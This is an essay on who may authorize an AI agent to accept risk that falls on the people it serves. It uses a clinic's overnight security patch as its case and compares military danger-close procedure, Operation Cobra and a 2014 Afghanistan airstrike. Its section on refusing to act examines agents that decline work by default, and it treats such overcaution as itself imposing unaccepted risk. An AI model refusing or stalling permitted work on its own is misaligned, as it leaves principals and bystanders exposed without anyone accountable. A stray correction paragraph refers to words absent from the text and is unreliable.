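# Who may authorize an AI agent to accept risk to its own principals

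## What does it mean for an agent to accept risk for the people it serves?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools or accounts to take actions, rather than only answering questions. People use agents to book travel, pay invoices, write and run software, and look after computer systems overnight. When one of these actions goes wrong, someone can usually undo it. Sometimes, though, every option an agent has could hurt the people it works for, including doing nothing. Someone then has to decide which risk to accept, and it is not at all obvious that the agent should make that decision.

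Long before computers, people made decisions whose risks fell on those they served. When a surgeon operates, for example, the patient bears the risk. Armies have a formal rule for one version of this problem, the danger-close rule, which requires a commander to accept responsibility before fire lands near friendly troops. The rules for AI agents are still unsettled, and writers on the subject disagree about who counts as a principal, the party an agent acts for.

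### The clinic at night

A small medical clinic keeps its appointments in a system that a software company sells and runs. The company has built an AI agent into the system, using a model from a separate developer. At night the agent uses an administrator account to monitor the server, respond to alerts and install updates. The clinic's owner, a doctor, switched the agent on, told it to keep the system secure and running, and is now asleep.

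At two in the morning, the maker of the underlying database publishes an urgent fix for a flaw that intruders are already using elsewhere. The notice warns that the fix has scrambled stored records on some older installations, and the clinic has one of these. If the agent installs the fix, it may corrupt the appointment records, and a patient who needs a dose checked that week may never get the call. If the agent waits for the owner to wake up, an intruder may get in and copy the patients' details, or lock the system and demand money.

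The agent takes the precautions it can by making a backup, testing the fix on a copy of the system and tightening the firewall. The successful test is reassuring, but damage of this kind can stay hidden for days, and by then the backup is out of date. Some danger remains whether or not the agent applies the fix.

### Principals, risk-bearers and the person who accepts

A principal is a person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. The clinic's agent has three principals. The owner is its user, the software company is its operator (the business that deploys an agent and sets its instructions), and the third is the developer that made the model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists the same three types of principal, with the developer generally trusted most, then operators, then users. It distinguishes principals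 from people whose interests Claude should weigh but whose instructions Claude need not follow.

The patients are among those others. They give the agent no instructions, and most don't know it exists. They are risk-bearers, meaning people who would be harmed if the action went wrong, whether or not they approved it. The owner is a risk-bearer as well as a principal, since a ruined appointment book or a ransom demand would hurt the business. The software company and the developer could lose money and reputation. The patients are the only ones who could lose their health and the only ones with no say. Douglas and colleagues describe this position in *Ethical risk for AI* (2025), arguing that people can be at risk from an AI system simply because they depend on somebody else's decisions about it.

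*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "principal" more broadly, for any entity whose authority, identity or accountability bears on an action. Its top layer includes data subjects as well as users, so the patients would count as principals, and its lower layers include the agent itself and the database it calls. This definition suits the paper's purpose of tracing authority through a chain of software, but it suits the present question less well because it uses one word for both the people who can instruct the agent and the people who get hurt.

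Residual risk is the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution, where "risk" means the chance of a harm combined with its severity. The *Risk Management Framework* (2018) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets out how organizations should clear computer systems for use, assumes that some risk always remains. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision to go ahead despite a known residual risk, so an organization cannot accept a danger it has failed to notice. Under the NIST framework, a weakness that an organization accepts stays in the written assessment, and staff keep monitoring it for changes.

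The risk-acceptance authority is the person or office entitled to accept a given level of risk. NIST's version is the "authorizing official," a senior official who formally takes responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. A deputy may do nearly all the work leading up to the decision, including approving the security plans, analyzing the evidence and choosing remedies, but the official may not delegate the acceptance itself.

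That division of labor carries over to the clinic fairly well. The agent can find the fix, test it, estimate the danger on each side and lay out the options, and none of this means accepting the risk. The fit is looser in scope and timing, because NIST's official authorizes a whole system to operate after reviewing a package of documents, while the agent needs an answer about one action before dawn.

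### Running a risk, accepting one for others, imposing one

People use the phrase "taking a risk" for three acts that call for different justifications.

The simplest case is taking a risk oneself. If the clinic's owner installs the same doubtful fix on a home computer that holds only holiday photographs, the owner risks losing the photographs and needs no one's permission. An agent that helps is carrying out the owner's choice about the owner's own affairs.

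Accepting a risk for people one serves or commands differs from accepting it for oneself, because the person who decides is not the one who may be harmed. The right to decide comes from an existing relationship, such as medical care, employment or command, which also brings duties to the people at risk. Forbes (2015) describes the military case in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, a US Air Force briefing on environmental, safety and health hazards, stating that the people who operate and maintain the equipment face the danger, while the officials who acquire it do not.

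When an agent imposes a risk on outsiders, even that relationship is missing. Suppose an intruder takes over the clinic's server and uses it to attack a pharmacy across town. The pharmacy never dealt with the clinic, and nobody at the clinic has the authority to accept that risk on its behalf.

The question of who may authorize an AI agent to accept risk concerns the middle case. This case includes the patients indirectly, because the agent serves the owner and the owner serves the patients. In practice, it can be hard to separate the people being served from outsiders. NIST has its official weigh risks to "individuals, other organizations, or the Nation" in a single decision. This is convenient for an agency, but it obscures that some of those people were never under the agency's care.

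Deciding for other people also means choosing whose caution to apply. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers an agent that acts as a proxy, reproducing its user's attitude to risk, and compares such an agent with financial advisers and lawyers, whose duties to their clients vary considerably by profession. The idea is attractive when the user is also the one who stands to lose, as an adviser's client does. It goes wrong at the clinic, because an agent that copied a bold owner would be gambling with the patients' treatment to suit the owner's temperament.

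A prior question is which human the agent stands in for. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. Thoma has in mind agents that make decisions without constant human input but cannot bear moral responsibility for them, and so must be standing in for some human. That human could be the individual who would otherwise have faced the choice, here the clinic's owner, or someone who controls many agents at once, such as a designer or a regulator.

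The answer affects what the agent should do. A person facing a single choice may reasonably prefer the option with the milder worst case, even if it does somewhat worse on average. Someone looking at thousands of similar choices together has little reason for such caution, Thoma argues, because going by the averages will almost certainly turn out better over the whole lot. So the developer, with every clinic in mind, might want the fix installed, while this owner, with one appointment book, would rather wait. (The argument from averages does need the outcomes to be largely independent of one another. A single faulty fix could scramble the records of every clinic with the same old database on the same night.)

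### Permission to use a tool

The clinic's agent has an administrator account and an instruction to keep the system secure, so in one sense it already has permission to install the fix. But the word "permission" can cover several things. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for limiting what agents do, distinguishes the tools an agent can call from what it may do with them. A permission allows a specific operation. A grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens the grant. Having one of these does not automatically give the agent the next. For example, an agent with access to a document may still lack the authority to send it to anyone.

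Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that a valid credential does not show that the right principal authorized this particular action, for this task, in these circumstances. Bucci and Lu call this the difference between capability and authority in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They add that no automated system generates its own authority.

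An agent may have permission to act even though nobody entitled to accept the risk has done so. Suppose the account is valid, the operation is on the list of permitted operations, and the owner did ask for a secure system. The owner was thinking of ordinary updates when giving that instruction, so nobody with the right to accept the danger of scrambled records has considered it and decided to take it. Bucci and Lu make a similar point when they observe that a system can stay within its authorized scope and still do damage if whoever set the scope defined it badly.

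Better-drafted permissions would narrow the gap. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation to an agent as a contract that fixes constraints and purposes as well as who acts for whom. But even a careful contract can become outdated. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) finds that several recent permission systems for agents derive authority mainly from policy, task context or the user's intent, and not from evidence that the action is still safe. The clinic's agent, for example, has the same permissions as yesterday even though the evidence changed at two in the morning.

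A single permission can both authorize an action and accept its risk if the person who gives it knows about the danger and has the standing to accept it. An owner who writes "install urgent security fixes at night, even if we might lose some bookings" has accepted a class of risks beforehand. This is advance authorization, which covers a defined class of actions under stated conditions, so an instruction like "keep the system secure" is too vague to count.

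In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) explain how an agent can overlook the difference. They use the term "zone of indifference," from the study of organizations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without stopping to think. For current AI systems, they argue, the zone covers any request that does not trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction, and a routine security update does neither. They want agents to challenge a request or ask a human when it looks technically safe but is doubtful in context. They also want tighter limits on irreversible actions. Those limits are sensible in general but help less at the clinic, because waiting can also lead to irreversible harm, such as the theft of a patient's medical history.

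### Refusing to act

An agent that declines to install the fix is still making a decision that affects the patients. The server keeps its flaw, and the patients go on bearing the risk of an intruder, even though nobody has accepted that risk for them.

Security engineers have good reasons for the opposite instinct. Bucci and Lu state the usual rule that a system should decline to act when it cannot confirm its authority, even if the cause is only a network outage. The rule works well for payments and disclosures, where holding back the money or the file does no harm. At the clinic, following the same rule in effect means choosing the intruder over the scrambled records, and whoever configured the default made that choice, very likely without knowing it. Bucci and Lu see part of this difficulty. They note that refusal also has consequences for governance, and they want organizations to define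 in advance when an agent may refuse.

Anthropic tells its models that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe.'" Yet the same document describes stopping as a "null action" that is rarely harmful, and asks Claude to comply when Anthropic genuinely orders a pause. The two passages are compatible only if "rarely" allows for cases where stopping does harm.

 

(Correction: the words "I-beams of the same structure or not" are a slip of mine and should be deleted. The sentence should read: "The two passages are compatible only if 'rarely' leaves room for nights like this one.")

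An agent's decision to refuse on its own also differs from a developer's order to pause because no person made the decision, so others have no one to hold accountable for it.

The US Air Force had the same problem with aircraft. Defense Department policy required a designated official to accept a known hazard before anyone faced it. Forbes pointed out that this requirement can't be met when engineers discover a new hazard in a system already in use, because the crews already face it. The policy then required someone to either accept the hazard instantly or suspend use of the entire system, a situation Forbes called "impossible."

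The clinic's agent could disconnect the server until morning. That would shut out the intruder, but also the out-of-hours doctors, who use the same connection to look up records when one of the clinic's patients falls ill at night.

So whatever the agent does, the patients bear some risk. The owner cannot get out of bed for every minor update, so the agent must be free to accept small risks under general instructions, but a named person must decide on larger ones. How much risk should require such a decision? Should the owner, the software company, the developer or, in some form, the patients themselves make it?

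## How do armies decide to fire close to their own troops?

Soldiers who call for an air attack on a nearby enemy are in much the same position as the clinic. The bomb might hurt them, and so might the enemy if no bomb falls. The US armed forces have a written procedure that gives one person the choice between these risks.

In close air support, aircraft attack an enemy so near to friendly troops that pilots and ground forces must coordinate each attack in detail. According to the Marine Corps Training Command, "close" depends on the situation, not on a particular distance. An attack is "danger close" when friendly troops are so near the target that the weapon has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of incapacitating a given soldier. Such an attack may go ahead only if the ground commander first accepts responsibility for the risk.

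The rule appears in the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), a manual that all the American services use. Brady's *Less Is More* (2021) traces the manual from its first edition in 1995 to a newer one in 2019, so some details of the 2014 procedure may be out of date. But the core of the rule has lasted since at least 1997, when the Air Land Sea Application Center's *J-FIRE Multiservice Procedures for the Joint Application of Firepower*, a pocket guide for combat units, included the one-in-a-thousand threshold and required the commander's initials.

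### From the request to the bomb

Suppose machine guns in a farm building have pinned down a platoon of thirty soldiers 300 meters to the south. The officer in charge on the ground decides to ask for an air attack. This officer is called the "supported commander" because the aircraft are there to support the officer's troops.

A platoon's request for air support goes by radio to an air support center. The headquarters in between listen in and can refuse the request, and their silence counts as consent. Once the senior ground headquarters approves, the center sends aircraft that are on call or diverts some from another task. These steps settle whether the platoon gets an aircraft, but not whether the aircraft should drop a bomb 300 meters from the troops.

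While the aircraft is on its way, the terminal attack controller prepares the attack. This is a specially qualified service member who directs the aircraft and speaks to the pilot on the commander's behalf. The controller works out the target's location and elevation, what it looks like from the air and what the commander wants done to it. The controller also needs the position of the nearest friendly troops, which the pilot will hear as a direction and distance from the target, such as "South 300." The nearest troops may not be the ones beside the controller, so the controller may have to ask around.

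The controller then looks up the weapon's risk-estimate distance, which is the distance from the target at which the probability of incapacitation, or Pi, falls to a stated value, usually 0.1 percent. In the 1997 guide, the 0.1 percent distance for an ordinary 500-pound bomb is 425 meters. At 300 meters from the target, the platoon is 125 meters too close to meet that threshold. Weapons have changed since 1997, so the old figures only illustrate the method.

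A different weapon might solve the problem. The 1997 danger-close distance is 150 meters for a 30-millimeter aircraft cannon and 100 meters for a Maverick missile, so an aircraft could attack the farm building with either while the troops stayed outside that distance. If the troops are still at risk, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want the controller to consult the commander and weigh the alternatives before anyone uses a weapon. They also recommend that the aircraft fly parallel to the friendly line, so that a bomb that lands long or short falls along the line of flight and not on the troops.

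Suppose the only aircraft within reach carries 500-pound bombs. The controller has chosen the best direction of attack, and the platoon is as low in its ditch as it can get. The commander must now accept the residual risk or call off the attack. To accept the risk, the commander gives their initials to the controller, who passes them to the aircraft.

The controller sends the pilot a standard radio message called the nine-line brief, which covers how to approach, what to hit, where the friendly troops are and how to leave. After the nine lines, the controller adds any restrictions on the attack, including the words "danger close" and the commander's initials. The pilot must repeat every restriction back, which gives them a chance to catch a mistake or omission before the attack.

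American crews must repeat the initials but need not repeat the position of the friendly troops unless the controller asks. NATO procedure requires crews to repeat the position too. The NATO version seems better, because a pilot who has the troops' position wrong endangers them more than one who has misheard the initials.

Next, the controller checks that the pilot has found the right target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require this check on every attack, however urgent. The pilot normally calls "in" at the start of the final run, and the controller gives one of three answers. "Cleared hot" permits the pilot to release the weapon, "continue dry" permits the run but not the release, and "abort" ends the attack. Controllers may say "cleared" only when they want the pilot to release a weapon, because a pilot who hears the word unclearly might release one by mistake.

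After that, there is very little anyone can do, because the weapon typically arrives in less than thirty seconds and only a few types can change course on the way. A commander who wants that option has to approve a plan for it beforehand, including where the diverted weapon will land. The manual's rule here is that "silence is not consent," the opposite of its rule for aircraft requests.

### Accepting, directing and releasing

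The procedure keeps apart three kinds of authority that people easily run together.

The supported commander has the authority to accept the risk. The controller may know far more about bombs and may have done all the calculations, but the initials sent to the aircraft must be the commander's. NIST's authorizing official has a similar role, but the commander is a closer match for the clinic because both decisions concern a single action and must be made within minutes.

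The controller directs the attack, deciding how to guide the pilot to the target and whether the aircraft's approach is safe, and can stop the attack at any point before release. The commander's acceptance of the risk doesn't oblige the controller to let an attack continue. If the aircraft comes in on the wrong heading, with its nose toward the platoon, the controller should call "abort".

The commander has the authority to release the weapon and delegates it to the controller for a specific engagement. The controller passes it to the pilot by saying "cleared hot," and the pilot drops the bomb. A danger-close attack also requires the commander to accept the risk at that distance, so a controller may have valid authority to clear weapons but still lack that acceptance. The clinic's agent likewise had valid authority to act but lacked the required acceptance of risk.

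The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold the ground commander, rather than the aircrew, responsible for the result, provided the crew have told the commander everything relevant that they know and have the correct target. A pilot who sees soldiers where the brief had none, and keeps quiet, can't rely on the commander's initials. The commander accepted the risk based on what other people reported, so the acceptance depends on those reports being accurate and complete.

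The manual describes the attack as a "two-way dialogue and agreement" between crew and controller, but it also instructs crews to treat the brief as an order. The two are compatible if the crew raise any concerns before the attack and carry it out once the commander has heard them. It must often be hard to tell whether that discussion is over in a fast fight, when the pilot has been overhead for three minutes and the commander is under fire.

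### What "one in a thousand" measures

The 0.1 percent figure sounds like a soldier's chance of getting hurt. It is narrower than that.

The Air Land Sea Application Center uses the five-minute assault criterion, which counts a soldier as incapacitated if an attack leaves them physically unable to function in an assault within five minutes. The calculation assumes that the soldier is lying flat and wearing winter clothing and a helmet.

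This definition excludes many injuries, such as a lost finger that doesn't stop a soldier from fighting or a wound that becomes disabling an hour later. So the chance of some injury at the 0.1 percent distance must be higher than one in a thousand. Posture and clothing also matter, since someone kneeling in a summer shirt to work a radio is a larger and less protected target for fragments than the soldier in the calculation.

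The criterion makes sense for a commander in the middle of a fight, who needs to know how many soldiers will still be able to fight after the bomb goes off. But it's a poor measure of how much harm the soldiers are risking, which they might reasonably care about more.

An aircraft often drops several bombs in a row, called a stick. The analysts model the stick as a line on the ground, parallel to the friendly front. They assume that the center bomb lands exactly at the line's midpoint and that one soldier is directly to the side of that point. They then use the weapon's fragmentation pattern, meaning how its pieces of metal spread, to find how far away the soldier must be for Pi to fall to 0.1 percent.

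The distances in the public tables also account for a bomb under the wing hanging some distance from the middle of the aircraft, and for the rack pushing it farther sideways on release. Other assumptions about how aircraft deliver each weapon are in a secret companion manual, so readers can't tell from the public tables how much ordinary aiming error the distances allow for.

The 1997 table gives the same distance, 425 meters, for laser-guided and unguided 500-pound bombs, even though guided bombs are more accurate. The distance is based on the cautious assumption that the guidance fails and the bomb falls like an unguided one.

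The model has one soldier and a whole stick of bombs, so the percentage is the risk to each soldier from each attack, not from each bomb. For a Maverick, the model assumes that an attack is a single missile. For a cannon, an attack is the whole burst.

### What the figure leaves out

The model assumes a weapon reliability of 1.0, meaning that every weapon works. It excludes defects such as a bent fin or a faulty fuse, and includes only mild guidance failures, in which the bomb falls as an unguided one would.

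The table also leaves out terrain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that buildings, trees, the height of the target and the way the aircraft delivers the weapon can change Pi significantly, in either direction. The platoon is probably safer in its ditch than the table suggests, but the table could understate the risk if the platoon were lying on an open slope facing the farm building.

The model also starts from the intended point of impact, so it doesn't account for the chance that somebody intends the wrong point. Even a good coordinate has some error. The manual sorts coordinates into six categories of accuracy, and in the third best, the target lies within 16 to 30 meters of the stated position nine times out of ten. An error of that size may not matter much at 300 meters from the troops, but it could at 100 meters.

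Mistakes can be far larger. A controller who swaps two digits in a latitude may send the bomb to the wrong place, and a platoon that has moved since its last report may be where the controller thinks there are no troops. The manual mentions friendly-fire incidents that began when controllers entered a friendly position in an air request as a point for the aircraft to fly to.

The 0.1 percent figure applies when the bomb works, it is aimed at the right place, and the troops are where everyone thinks they are. The commander has to judge the risk that one of these conditions doesn't hold. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list factors to consider, such as how well trained the unit is, how old the information is and how confident the staff are about friendly positions, but they offer no way to turn these into a number, and it's hard to see how they could. A commander who is fairly sure that the platoon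 is in the ditch could easily be wrong much more often than one time in a thousand.

The Air Land Sea Application Center warns that its distances are for combat and are not minimum safe distances for peacetime training. Soldiers in combat run the risk from the bomb to escape a greater risk from the enemy. On a training range there is no enemy, and the unit can move everyone back before the bomb is dropped. A one-in-a-thousand risk to each soldier would be far too high for an exercise that a unit repeats all year, so training calls for wider margins.

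### Thirty soldiers at the line

One in a thousand is small for one soldier. The commander, however, is responsible for all thirty.

If all thirty soldiers in the platoon are exactly at the 425-meter line, each has a 0.999 chance of getting through one attack without being incapacitated. Assuming their outcomes are independent, the chance that all thirty do so is 0.999³⁰, or about 0.970, which leaves about a 3 percent chance of at least one casualty.

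Now suppose aircraft attack ten times. Soldiers are then exposed 300 times in total to a one-in-a-thousand risk, so the chance of no casualties is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.741. The chance of at least one casualty has grown to 26 percent, although each attack only just met the limit of one in a thousand per soldier.

The ten attacks may not each need a separate decision, because controllers sometimes use Type 3 control, in which a single clearance covers several attacks within set limits of time, place and target. This resembles the advance authorization that the clinic's owner might have given. The initials go in the brief before the clearance, so one set could apparently cover every attack that follows. A commander who accepts a 3 percent chance of losing someone while thinking of one bomb may therefore have accepted a much higher risk across all the attacks.

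The danger also rises quickly inside the line. In the 1997 table, Pi for the same bomb reaches 10 percent at 250 meters. If thirty soldiers are at that distance, a single attack has about a 96 percent chance of causing at least one casualty, and causes three on average. The commander's initials are the same at 250 meters as at 424. The brief includes the distance, so a pilot with the right table could work out the difference in risk, but the initials don't show that the commander has done so.

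All these calculations assume that what happens to one soldier is independent of what happens to the others. This may be roughly right for stray fragments at long range, where one fragment hits one person, but it's badly wrong for a stray bomb, which can hit the whole platoon at once.

In an extreme case, a bomb falls in the ditch once in every thousand attacks and incapacitates all thirty soldiers, while the other 999 attacks hurt nobody. Each soldier's risk is still one in a thousand, and the average number of casualties per attack is still 0.03. But the chance of any casualty in one attack has dropped from 3 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of losing the entire platoon has risen from practically zero to 0.1 percent.

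Real attacks presumably carry both kinds of risk. The table below adds a mixed case, with the usual independent fragments plus a stray bomb that hits everyone in one of every 10,000 attacks, a rate invented for illustration.

| How the harm happens | At least one casualty, one attack | At least one casualty, ten attacks | Three or more casualties, one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fragments only | 3% | 26% | 4 in a million |
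| Stray bomb only, once in 1,000 attacks | 0.1% | 1% | 1,000 in a million |
| Independent fragments, plus a stray bomb once in 10,000 attacks | 3% | 26% | 104 in a million |

In the mixed case, the stray bomb barely changes the chance of losing someone, but it makes losing three or more soldiers about 26 times as likely. A commander who looked only at the 3 percent would miss this. So would one who relied on the published distances, because the model behind them leaves out stray bombs.

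The ten attacks may not be independent either. If the platoon is 150 meters closer to the target than the controller believes, it's closer for all ten. The 26 percent is a fair estimate only if the controller checks everyone's position again before each attack and gets it right.

### Artillery and mortars

Artillery crews also use the term "danger close", but for a simpler rule. An observer who wants artillery or mortar fire sends a "call for fire" to the people who calculate how to aim the guns. In the 1997 guide, the observer adds "danger close" if friendly troops are within 600 meters of the target. The distance is 750 meters for five-inch naval guns and 2,000 meters for rocket artillery.

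These round numbers leave out a lot. A small 60-millimeter mortar and a 155-millimeter howitzer have the same 600-meter line, though the howitzer's shell is far more destructive. The line is a warning that makes everyone more careful.

Inside the line, the observer must also use "creeping" adjustment. For naval guns, this means aiming the first salvo off to the side and then moving the fire toward the target in steps of 50 meters. The observer can see where each salvo lands before asking for the next, and so may catch an error of 100 meters while the shells are still landing a safe distance from the troops. A pilot dropping a stick of bombs can't adjust this way, because the whole stick falls on one pass.

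The call-for-fire formats in the 1997 guide have no place for a commander's initials, perhaps partly because gunners can correct their aim in small steps and depend less on a single decision. For an air attack, most of the precautions have to come before the weapons are released, including the commander's acceptance of the risk.

### What changes at the line

Moving the platoon from 430 meters to 420 barely changes its danger, but it crosses the line that determines who must make a decision. Outside the line, the commander can authorize the attack, delegate the release of weapons and leave distance to the controller. Inside it, the controller must tell the commander that this attack could hurt the commander's own soldiers and get an initialed answer.

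The rule sets no minimum distance for the attack. The Air Land Sea Application Center advises against using a few weapons near troops in contact with the enemy, including bombs that scatter mines, but a commander may accept an ordinary bomb at 250 meters if the situation is bad enough. If the enemy is about to overrun the platoon, a high chance of three casualties may be better than what would probably happen without the bomb. A flat ban would rule out the attack for every platoon, whatever the enemy was about to do.

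The rule also doesn't favor accepting the risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that close air support is not always the best option. The commander can wait for an aircraft with a cannon, try to pull the platoon back under smoke, or decide that the machine guns are less dangerous than the bomb.

Requiring the commander's initials means that someone has to raise the question of danger to friendly troops, and a particular person has to answer it before the bomb falls. Otherwise, the controller might assume that the commander has considered the danger, the commander might assume that the controller would have mentioned it, and the pilot might assume that the two of them have talked. The initials don't make the bomb any safer, and a hurried commander could give them without much thought. Whether the platoon's own leader or somebody more senior should decide, and what to do when the commander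 is out of reach, are separate questions.

The initials also don't cover every strike that hits friendly troops. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center, they show that the commander accepts the risk of *intentional* delivery inside the 0.1 percent distance. If a crew aims at a target 600 meters from the platoon but hits the platoon by mistake, the attack was never danger close, and no commander had to accept the risk. The rule depends on where people intend the bomb to land and where they believe their troops are.

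The initials cover only friendly troops. If a family is sheltering in the cellar of the farm building, a separate procedure covers the danger to them. A certified analyst makes any formal estimate of the harm to civilians, and the rules of engagement determine which commander must approve it. The platoon's commander, who can accept the risk to the platoon, may have to ask a superior about the risk to the family.

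## What do the casualty records show?

The risk figure used in a danger-close decision is valid only if the bomb lands where the crew aims it and the troops are where the commander thinks they are. Records of friendly fire, meaning harm an army's weapons do to its own side, give some idea of how those conditions fail. The records are patchy, but two incidents are documented well enough to reconstruct who accepted which risks.

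### Operation Cobra, July 1944

Six weeks after landing in Normandy, the Allied armies still held only a strip of coast about twenty miles deep. Lieutenant General Omar Bradley, who commanded the US First Army, wanted to break out near the town of Saint-Lô. In Operation Cobra, about 1,500 heavy bombers and 1,100 smaller aircraft would smash the German positions just south of a straight road, and American infantry would then attack across it. *Amicicide* (Shrader, 1982), a survey of friendly fire written for the US Army, describes the target as a rectangle 7,000 yards wide and 2,500 yards deep.

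Heavy bombers were poorly suited to bombing so close to friendly troops. Carafano, an Army officer who studied the ethics of the operation, reports that on average only 90 percent of bombs fell within a thousand yards of their target, and Bradley's infantry would be waiting just north of the road.

Moving the infantry well back would have protected them, but the Germans might have recovered before the infantry arrived. This had happened in Operation Charnwood, an earlier attack, after Allied troops withdrew 6,000 yards. So Bradley offered to pull back 800 yards. The air commanders first wanted almost three miles, came down to 3,000 yards and settled for 1,200. Fighter-bombers, which were smaller and supposedly more accurate, would attack the 250-yard strip nearest the road, so the heavy bombers' targets would start about 1,500 yards from the troops.

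These distances were a compromise between two groups of officers with different worries. Nobody derived them from a stated chance of casualties, as planners do under the modern 0.1 percent rule. According to Tison's *St-Lo-Periers* (2014), the Eighth Air Force, which supplied the heavy bombers, later reported having warned that even 3,000 yards would not rule out gross bombing errors.

The two groups also disagreed about the direction of approach. Bradley wanted the bombers to fly along the road, so that a bomb falling long or short would stay on the German side. The airmen wanted to come in from the north, over the American troops, because the target was several miles wide from that side but only about a mile wide from the end. They doubted that so many bombers could cross the narrow end in an hour, and they expected crowded planes to stray sideways and bomb the Americans anyway. Flying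 along the front would also keep the planes over the German guns for longer.

Bradley and the air commanders met outside London on July 19. Bradley left in good spirits and later wrote that he had flatly refused to let the bombers approach over the troops. In their notes after the meeting, air officers described him as "prepared to accept such casualties no matter which way the planes approached." Carafano found no joint record of the agreement, and thinks the airmen probably settled on the northern approach after Bradley had gone. Bradley therefore believed he had accepted the risk from bombers flying along the road, while the airmen believed he had accepted short bombing from any direction.

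The first attack came on July 24. Cloud covered the target, so the commanders recalled the planes, but some crews never got the message. In one formation the lead bombardier had trouble with the bomb release and dropped early, and the fifteen planes behind him did the same. The bombs landed about 2,000 yards north of the road, among soldiers of the 30th Infantry Division, many of whom were waiting in the open to attack. Bombs that fell short that day killed 25 Americans and wounded 131.

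Atkinson (2010) recounts in *Operation COBRA and the Breakout at Normandy* that Bradley was furious to learn the bombers had come in over the troops, and accused the air forces of having "simply lied." Air Chief Marshal Leigh-Mallory, the senior airman involved, claimed not to have known about the change either. His written order had not specified a direction.

Bradley now knew which way the bombers would approach and what happened when bombs fell short, whatever he had believed on July 19. He could repeat the attack, cancel the bombing, or insist on an approach along the road, which would lose him the single heavy blow he wanted. By Bradley's account, the airmen refused to approach from any direction but the north. The Eighth Air Force had asked its three bomber divisions that evening whether to change direction, and all three thought the northern approach was safest for the troops. Bradley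 agreed to repeat the attack the next day.

On July 25, 1,495 heavy bombers attacked. Cloud forced them below their planned height, so bombardiers had to recalculate their settings in the air. Smoke and dust hid the road, and some crews mistook a parallel road three miles to the northeast for the right one. In two cases, bombers dropped their loads 2,800 to 3,000 yards short. Less than 3 percent of the bombs landed on the American lines. Most accounts put American losses at 111 killed and 490 wounded, while Carafano gives about 108 and 472 for VII Corps, the formation making the ground attack.

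Bradley had accepted the risk knowingly this time, but the soldiers were no better prepared for it. In the early hours VII Corps assured its commanders that no bombs would fall north of the road. Some units were 800 yards back or less, and others had no orders to dig in. On one of the two days, a platoon cheered the bombers on until bombs began to land among them. Foxholes protected soldiers from fragments, though not from direct hits. The commanders had not taken reasonable precautions, so part of the risk that Bradley accepted was avoidable rather than residual.

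The bombing also shattered the German defense, as Bradley wanted, and more than 100,000 troops poured through the gap. One officer at the front thought every man in the company would want the bombs just as close another time. Carafano argues that withdrawing the frontline troops 3,000 yards would have kept their casualties to a minimum without hurting the attack much, because the short bombing delayed the infantry anyway. That seems right for most of the bombs, but the worst errors reached almost exactly 3,000 yards, so even the airmen's figure left no margin.

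### The strike near Arghandab, June 2014

Bombing has since become far more accurate. Carafano cites an estimate that hitting a given spot took 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and one in Kosovo. In Afghanistan in 2014, two bombs landed where the crew aimed them and killed six soldiers on the crew's own side.

On June 9, American and Afghan soldiers had finished searching a valley near Arghandab and were waiting for helicopters at three places. U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) is the official account of what followed. The ground commander, an Army Special Forces captain, was with the terminal attack controller at one of the three places. A second group was in a valley about a kilometer away. A B-1B bomber flew a five-mile orbit around the area.

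At 7:22 p.m. the controller gave the bomber crew the three positions and told them that all friendly troops were within 100 meters of one of them. Less than half an hour later, the group in the valley came under fire. Five of its soldiers climbed a ridge to get off the low ground and shoot back, and a sixth joined them. According to the newspaper Air Force Times, one of the leaders at the commander's position heard about the move, but the news didn't properly reach the commander or the controller. The crew's information about friendly positions was now out of date.

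At 7:54 the crew saw muzzle flashes about 150 meters from the group's reported position. The controller had told them that friendly troops wore infrared strobes, flashing lights visible through night-vision equipment, and that anyone without one was an enemy. When asked, the crew said they could not see any strobes.

The soldiers on the ridge were wearing strobes, but the crew was looking through the bomber's targeting pod, a set of cameras and sensors that cannot detect strobes. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the pilots' night-vision goggles could detect strobes up to 7,000 meters away, but the plane was about 1,000 meters beyond that range. The crew, the controller and the Special Forces team all believed that the pod could detect strobes.

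Looking for strobes through the pod therefore could not show who was on the ridge, since the crew would have given the same answer whoever was there. The clinic's agent has a milder version of this problem, because its successful test could not rule out hidden damage.

At 8:01 the controller sent the nine-line brief and asked for two bombs on the ridge. The brief put the nearest friendly troops 300 meters to the west, although the controller had earlier reported them about 150 meters to the southeast. Nobody in the bomber questioned the change. The crew needed to compare the new position with the earlier report, because reading it back would only have repeated the controller's mistake.

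The bomber made three passes without releasing anything. On the fourth, about twenty-one minutes after the brief, it dropped two 500-pound bombs on the ridge, killing five American soldiers and one Afghan.

By the 1997 table, the strike was danger close whether the nearest troops were 300 meters away or 150. A commander applying the rule would have been accepting the risk of fragments reaching the soldiers still in the valley, but the soldiers in the greatest danger were directly under the bombs. Asking for the commander's initials could have saved them only if it had made someone recheck where everyone was. Central Command found that the rules of engagement allowed bombing in self-defense, so the decision didn't lack authority.

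Major General Jeffrey Harrigian, who led the investigation, concluded that the incident was "avoidable." He blamed the controller, the crew and the Special Forces leaders for losing track of positions, misunderstanding the equipment and communicating badly. The captain, Derrick Anderson, disputes this. He says in CBS News' *Why were five U.S. soldiers killed by an American bomber in Afghanistan?* that the soldiers on the ridge were inside what he considered the team's standard security perimeter. Another member of the team blamed the use of an aircraft that could not detect the usual night marker.

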